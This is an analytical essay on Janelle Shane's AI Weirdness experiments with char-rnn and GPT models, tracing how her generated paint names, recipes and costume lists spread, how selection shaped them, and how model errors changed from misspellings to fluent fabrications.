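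The same thing happened with four years of prompts from the drawing event Inktober, and Shane again raised the temperature, as she had with the 365 spells. According to AI Weirdness' *A.I.nktober*, at 1.0 the model mostly repeated copied words, and at 1.4 it ran words together in long chains such as "easily lowered very faint smeared pots". Char-rnn had misspelled words when a high temperature made it depart from a memorized spell, whereas GPT-2 produced ordinary English words that were not on the list, because it retained what it had learned in pre-training. GPT-2 also generates text in chunks that are often whole words, so an unlikely choice is less likely to cause a misspelling.

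Shane returned to paint colors in January 2022 with GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger model. She put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues, rather than training it on a list. She explained on AI Weirdness (2022) that real paint names led to more real names, copied from the internet or barely altered, so she used the garbled names from 2017 instead. GPT-3 then produced odd names such as "Hog Wash", but this was not an independent repeat of the first experiment, because char-rnn's output had set the style.

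The largest version of GPT-3, DaVinci, mostly followed each name with three valid color values, although Shane had not explained the format. The smallest, Ada, often failed. It gave "Blobsday" a red value of 504, "Painted Batman" one of 2179, and "Starbat" four values instead of three. Char-rnn had learned this format by its first checkpoint, but it had trained on 7,700 examples, while Ada had only a few in its prompt.

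DaVinci and Ada make a reasonable comparison of model size, but char-rnn and GPT-2 do not, because they also differ in pre-training and units of text. With GPT-3, the method changed as well, from training on a list to prompting. Testing the effect of pre-training alone would require training two copies of the same model on the same list, one pre-trained and one not. None of these posts reports such a test, but pre-training is still the most likely source of the correctly spelled words that were not on Shane's lists.

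### Back to char-rnn

Shane wrote in AI Weirdness' *Botober 2023* (2023) that the new chat models gave generic text that hardly varied from one attempt to the next, the opposite of the problem she had with paint colors. She was collecting drawing prompts for October, a yearly tradition on her blog, and got her favorites by raising GPT-4's temperature from the default of 1 to 1.2. A slightly lower temperature had helped with the paint colors, so the best setting does not carry over from one model to another.

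For the 2025 prompts, Shane returned to char-rnn, training it on about 800 vintage jello recipes. In AI Weirdness' *Botober 2025* (2025), she judged the results even less comprehensible than GPT-2's recipes from 2020. The recipe for "One Banana Salad", for example, contained no bananas. She still preferred the tiny network, partly because it drew only on the data she had given it.

In autumn 2026 Shane tried Gemma 3, one of Google's freely downloadable models, but gave up when it produced "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list (AI Weirdness, 2026). She then trained char-rnn on 42,000 racehorse names, a list she had first used in 2019. She chose char-rnn because she wanted strangeness. Gemma 3 was also more than a year old and far from the strongest model available, so one abandoned attempt is no evidence of what the best models could do with a careful prompt.

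In 2025, Shane generated Halloween costumes again, using a larger version of char-rnn than in 2017. She wrote on AI Weirdness (2025) that she couldn't tell whether the extra size helped. The costume list was several years old, so it did not include the 2025 film *KPop Demon Hunters*. When she asked the network to complete "Kpop", it produced "Kpop Bader Ginsburg" and "Kpop Dead of Turtles". She observed that larger models like ChatGPT also leave out any recent news or point of view missing from their training data.

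This is clearly true of char-rnn, and the next run showed that having the data may not be enough. Shane retrained the network after readers sent in new costumes, bringing the list to 8,362 entries. The list now included individual characters from the film and one mention of "K-Pop Demon Hunters", but "Kpop" still led to "Kpop dumpster" and "Kpop of Wood". Nothing in the list connected the characters to the film, and the one entry that named it used "K-Pop" rather than "Kpop".

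For larger models, the remark is too strong. Shane had already worked around a gap of this kind with GPT-3, whose training data ended in October 2019. In *Hi-vis Halloween*, on AI Weirdness, she opened the prompt with a few sentences about a virus that had ruled out big parties and asked for costumes visible from a distance. The model could build on those sentences because its pre-training covered viruses, parties and costumes in general. Char-rnn can also start from supplied text, but it can use that text only to the extent that its training list has taught it what tends to follow.

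Current chat systems can also search the web and read documents that a user supplies, so they can sometimes answer with facts missing from their training data. When Shane asked several chat models in 2023 to list drawing prompts from her earlier posts, Bing Chat, which had web search, gave real ones most often. She attributed this to slightly different default settings, though search seems at least as likely an explanation. But Bing usually gave a real prompt, such as "sluggalope", and then filled the rest of the list with prompts that had never appeared on her blog.

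## Why the lists spread in 2017 and what readers took from them

Shane's first recipes had been online for thirteen months when they began to spread. On March 28, 2017, a user of the community site MetaFilter linked to several of her recipe posts in a post titled *Completely Meat Chocolate Pie*. Readers quoted their favorite ingredients, such as "½ cup with no noodles", and pointed one another to her lists of superheroes and Pokémon. The Daily Dot interviewed her about the recipes around the same time.

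The pickup lines reached Engadget on April 10 and the Philippine press two days later, in *Pick up lines from a neural network, more miss than hit* (2017). The paint colors, which Shane posted on Wednesday, May 17, spread faster. By Friday afternoon, David Singer (2017), a software standards manager at Apple, had sent Ars Technica's story to a mailing list on web style standards and asked for "Dorkwood" and "Stanky Bean". The same day, AI Business' *These AI-Generated Paint Names Are Hilarious* (2017) quoted an interview Shane had given to Gizmodo. Meyer's article in The Atlantic appeared on May 22, and the literary magazine The Paris Review covered the story on May 25.

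Evelyn Lamb wrote in *Best of the Bots*, a post for the American Mathematical Society, that the paint colors "went viral". In September 2017, UC San Diego's *Engineering alumna trains neural networks to be creative to hilarious results* described an "onslaught of media coverage". Neither gave figures for readers or shares, and Shane does not seem to have published any. The evidence that the posts went viral is the number and variety of outlets that covered them.

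In October 2018 Shane wrote about her experiments for the New York Times. In AI Weirdness' *It’s neural net Halloween costume time*, she announced that she had trained a network on over 7,100 Halloween costumes and that Jessia Ma had illustrated many of the results. Alexandra March (2018) introduced the article in a Times newsletter of October 28 under the title "Your Next Halloween Costume? The Whimasy Arat". In the text, excerpted in Low's (2018) *What Happens When An Algorithm Interprets Your Halloween Costume*, Shane used the costumes to warn readers to expect AI to give them exactly what they asked for, and to check its suggestions before using them. A year and a half earlier, Gizmodo's *The First AI-Generated Paint Names Include ‘Homestar Brown’ and ‘Stanky Bean’* had presented her experiments simply as online fun.

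### What people found funny

The lists must have spread more easily because the items were short. Singer needed only four paint names for his joke, and Engadget put an entire pickup line under its headline. Even from the recipes, people mostly shared single ingredients. Shane told The Daily Dot that the network did best with highly structured text and very short phrases, so the material that suited it was also the easiest to quote.

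Another explanation is that the lists put the wrong content in a familiar form. A MetaFilter reader suggested that humor sets up an ordinary expectation and then breaks it, which would make neural networks good at comedy because they so often nearly get things right. The best evidence for this is a Language Log comment that Shane's metal bands, such as "Stormgarden" and "Inhuman Sand", were fairly plausible and therefore less hilarious. Almost anything can be the name of a band, but people expect a paint company to choose something attractive. Other readers wanted to use the paint colors as band names. In *Color Names We Love*, on the Straight Dope Message Board, one imagined the British disc jockey John Peel introducing the latest releases by Stanky Bean and Clardic Fug.

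Many journalists wrote about the pleasure of watching a machine fail. The Daily Dot called robots being bad at robot things "its own genre of humor" and joked that people would one day remember it in the camps. Digital Trends conceded board games and driving to the algorithms but said people were still "the masters of creativity". The timing may have added to the relief, since Google's AlphaGo was then defeating the world's best Go player, which Lamb mentioned in the same post as the paint colors. *The Robots Are Color-Blind, and Other News* (Piepenbring, 2017), in The Paris Review, reversed the joke by imagining robots that despised humans for enjoying color.

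It is less clear that the writer had to be a machine that learns for the lists to be funny. One MetaFilter reader had last laughed so hard at an older random recipe generator, which worked on "entirely different principles", and could not explain why broken recipes were so funny. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it suggests that a recipe with the wrong things in it can be funny without a story about a robot doing its best.

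The recipes were just as short, familiar and wrong in 2016, so those qualities don't explain why the lists spread in 2017. Chance probably played a large part. But by March 2017, readers who liked the recipes could go on to several other lists, and journalists who had covered one list had a reason to look at the next.

Readers also helped make the lists. One reader, Kate, compiled 3,765 disease names for Shane to use, according to AI Weirdness. Smithsonian magazine reported that the artist Shobana "Bob" Appavu illustrated the pickup lines and that another artist drew the Pokémon. Shane wrote in AI Weirdness (2017) that "The Fine Stranger", a name from her list of craft beers, became a real beer. On MetaFilter, a reader combined ingredients and instructions from different posts into a single recipe for "Beasy Mist". This participation can't have started the spread, because readers had supplied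 neither the recipes nor the pickup lines. It better explains why the lists kept coming and why people kept returning to them.

### Selection

Some readers were suspicious of the paint colors. One commenter on Language Log thought there were too many scatological names for a serious experiment, and another suspected that the network had a dictionary or some other text besides the paint list. Mark Liberman, the linguist who had posted the link, guessed that Shane had generated many more names and "picked the funniest ones".

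In late 2018 Shane told MIT Technology Review that with some data sets she published "maybe one out of a hundred" of the network's lines. She considered one good line in ten a very good rate, and often spent longer choosing lines than training the network. In 2017 she had told Gizmodo "I'm not changing a thing", but she was talking about the spelling. Readers could easily miss that she could leave every line unedited and still omit most of them.

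Shane also published long stretches of raw output, including in her second paint-color post and her comparison of game spells. In 2025 she printed a whole jello recipe on AI Weirdness before explaining that she had chosen her favorite ingredients and directions for that year's drawing prompts. People who knew the lists only from the press saw less of the raw output, because journalists chose from what she had already selected. "Turdly", for example, appears in Singer's email, Lamb's post, Hyperallergic and IFLScience's *An AI Was Trained To Create New Colors*.

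Unselected text can be dull. Silge (2018), in *TensorFlow, Jane Austen, and Text Generation*, trained a character-level network on *Pride and Prejudice* and printed ten passages drawn at random, at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.6. The passages keep returning to sisters, families, manners and subjects. Silge then picked out one line and put it in capitals: "It was to be sure the subject of the satisfaction of the word!" Two editors at MIT Technology Review had similar trouble when they trained textgenrnn on the plots of 360 Christmas films. Most of the sentences were still incomprehensible after dozens of attempts, and one of the editors' favorite synopses was just the word "Santa."

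Selection can also give readers a false idea of what a network tends to write. Suppose one paint name in fifty is rude, and the person choosing keeps half of the rude names but only one in fifty of the others. Rude names will then make up about a third of the published list, and the network will seem to write them far more often than it does. Readers also can't tell from a published list how often the network succeeds, because twenty good lines might come from 200 attempts or from 2,000. Throwing out gibberish makes the network look better than it is, but throwing out names as bland as real ones makes it look worse.

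Shane told The Daily Dot that the networks' failures were "a window into the inner structure of things", much as optical illusions are for human vision. Her example was "8 oz canned pomegranate crescents", which she took as a sign that the network had associated pomegranates with oranges. That may be right, but the same ingredient list includes canned pistachio stock, so the network may have put "canned" in front of all sorts of food. To tell the difference, one would have to count how often each food came after "canned" in a large sample of raw output.

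### "I forced a bot"

By 2018 the style was familiar enough to parody. The comedian Keaton Patti had been posting short scripts on Twitter that he said a bot had written after he forced it to watch 1,000 hours of something. AMS's *Return of the Bots* (2018) traces the format to a Harry Potter story that the group Botnik Studios wrote with a predictive-text keyboard and some human help. Patti's biggest success, posted on June 13, was a script for a commercial for Olive Garden, an American chain of Italian-style restaurants. In it, a waitress brings "pasta nachos" and a customer has a mouth full of "secret soup". The tweet had about 326,000 likes and 120,000 retweets by the time Erslev studied it in *I Forced a Bot to Read Over 1,000 Papers* (2019). Although a person wrote the script, it is the only text discussed here with a well-documented mass audience.

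Shane answered the next day in twelve tweets, some of which The Daily Dot (2018) reproduced. She explained that a network learns by example, so one trained on video would produce video, not a script with stage directions. A thousand hours would also require 120,000 different 30-second commercials. She contrasted Patti's script, whose characters stayed the same throughout, with a recipe by a real network that, as she put it in a tweet quoted by ScienceAlert, had forgotten its ingredients by the time it reached the directions.

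CUNY Graduate Center's *I Forced a Bot to Read 1,000 of My Blog Posts* (2018) summarizes another of Shane's arguments as a rule that words missing from the training data will not appear in the output, which would make "nachos" very unlikely. That is true of a program that chooses whole words, but char-rnn chooses letters, so it can form new words. Shane had told Gizmodo, for example, that "Hurky" was surely not in the paint list. Her conclusion about "nachos" still holds, because a letter-by-letter network would hardly ever produce that word by accident where a dish belongs.

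It is uncertain how many people believed the bot was real. Patti assured Tenbarge that it was, but added a winking face, and Tenbarge concluded in *People Are Confused and Delighted by This Viral Fake Olive Garden Commercial* that it did not exist. The Takeout's *This (Fake) Bot-Generated Olive Garden Commercial Is An Internet Treasure* at first presented the script as a bot's work and was later corrected. According to Gizmodo's *Don’t Be Fooled by the ‘Forced a Bot’ Meme*, many people were asking whether the bot was real. Erslev, who also read the replies, got the impression that relatively few had fallen for it, but neither gave a count. Erslev argues that the joke did not depend on belief, because Patti was making fun of bots as well as commercials. If so, people can enjoy writing that imitates a failing machine even when they know no machine was involved.

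Shane's signs for telling bot writing from human writing worked because there were things neural networks could not yet do. She told Futurism, in an article republished as World Economic Forum's *3 steps to help you work out whether something was written by a bot*, that "for many years yet" a person would have done most of the work on any well-written story with a coherent plot and clever wordplay. This forecast was soon out of date. Two years later she wrote on AI Weirdness about games that GPT-3's longer memory made possible. A pre-trained model already has plenty of information about nachos and stage directions, so it can write an Olive Garden commercial without being given any examples. Current models can also take in video and produce a script. A consistent cast of characters is therefore no longer evidence of a human author.

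Garbled text was never good evidence that a machine wrote it. Erslev quotes a disjointed poem about a ukulele by a human writer, Aaron Koh. On a website where visitors guess whether a person or a program wrote a poem, 67% chose the program. By January 2024, improvements in AI had made hoaxes that passed off human writing as AI output more believable. Willison said of a comedy special attributed to an AI by its makers that viewers without the context would probably believe them, because AI output had improved so much in a year. A spokesperson then confirmed that a man named Chad Kultgen had written the whole special.

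### From obvious errors to fluent ones

Shane still thinks the mistakes are useful. She told Scientific American that glitches are a fun way to build intuition about what AI can be trusted to do. One of her examples was a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023. Image-labeling programs described its spots anyway, because the internet had hardly any pictures of spotless giraffes. She also said that the kinds of mistakes had stayed the same since the beginning, which was one reason she was willing to write a book in 2019 about such a fast-changing subject.

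*The Post-'Weirdness' Era of Machine-Generated Jokes* (Evalyn, 2023) describes a sharper break, calling commercial AIs "confident bullshitters, not bumbling failures". The slides compare candy-heart messages from ChatGPT with those Shane's char-rnn produced in 2018 after training on 366 real ones. Char-rnn's messages included "STANK LOVE" and "LOVE 2000 HOGS YEA", as Inverse reported at the time. Shane agrees that something has been lost, and told Scientific American that a pickup line from a current model would probably be "a depressing remix" of lines from the internet. But the comparison is probably unfair to ChatGPT as a test of which program is funnier, since Shane usually published only her favorites.

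Shane's remark about mistakes is wrong if it covers spelling, because non-words like "teaspoop" and "Retchion" had largely disappeared from her results by the time she used GPT-2. The error that has lasted is false content in a plausible form. The credit in the "Good Ponesed Dressing" recipe would have been an ordinary fabricated reference if the name had been a normal one instead of "IObass Cindypissong". Shane described on AI Weirdness how GPT-4 likewise made up new drawing prompts when she asked for her old ones.

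Evalyn is right that the errors look different, but char-rnn's output wasn't hedged either. "Preheat oven to 3500 8 minutes", from Evalyn's slides, is as direct as any correct instruction. The errors differ in how much a reader has to know to catch them. Anyone who has used an oven can reject that line, but spotting a dangerous entry in a well-written field guide takes knowledge of mushrooms. Shane told Scientific American that people were selling AI-generated mushroom guides containing dangerous advice, which she had not foreseen. She also said that people were trusting chatbots on questions like what is poisonous to dogs because the answers were coherent.

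Readers of the 2017 lists could have learned that a network can imitate the form of a recipe with no check on whether anyone could cook it, which is still useful to know. They could also have learned to expect a network's mistakes to be easy to see, a risky assumption that the 2018 advice on spotting bots encouraged. Nobody seems to have tested which idea stayed with readers.

Shane now advises against using generative AI when a correct answer matters. This advice is too broad, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. She makes a similar exception for drug discovery, where researchers use specialized AI to suggest promising combinations and then test them in the lab.
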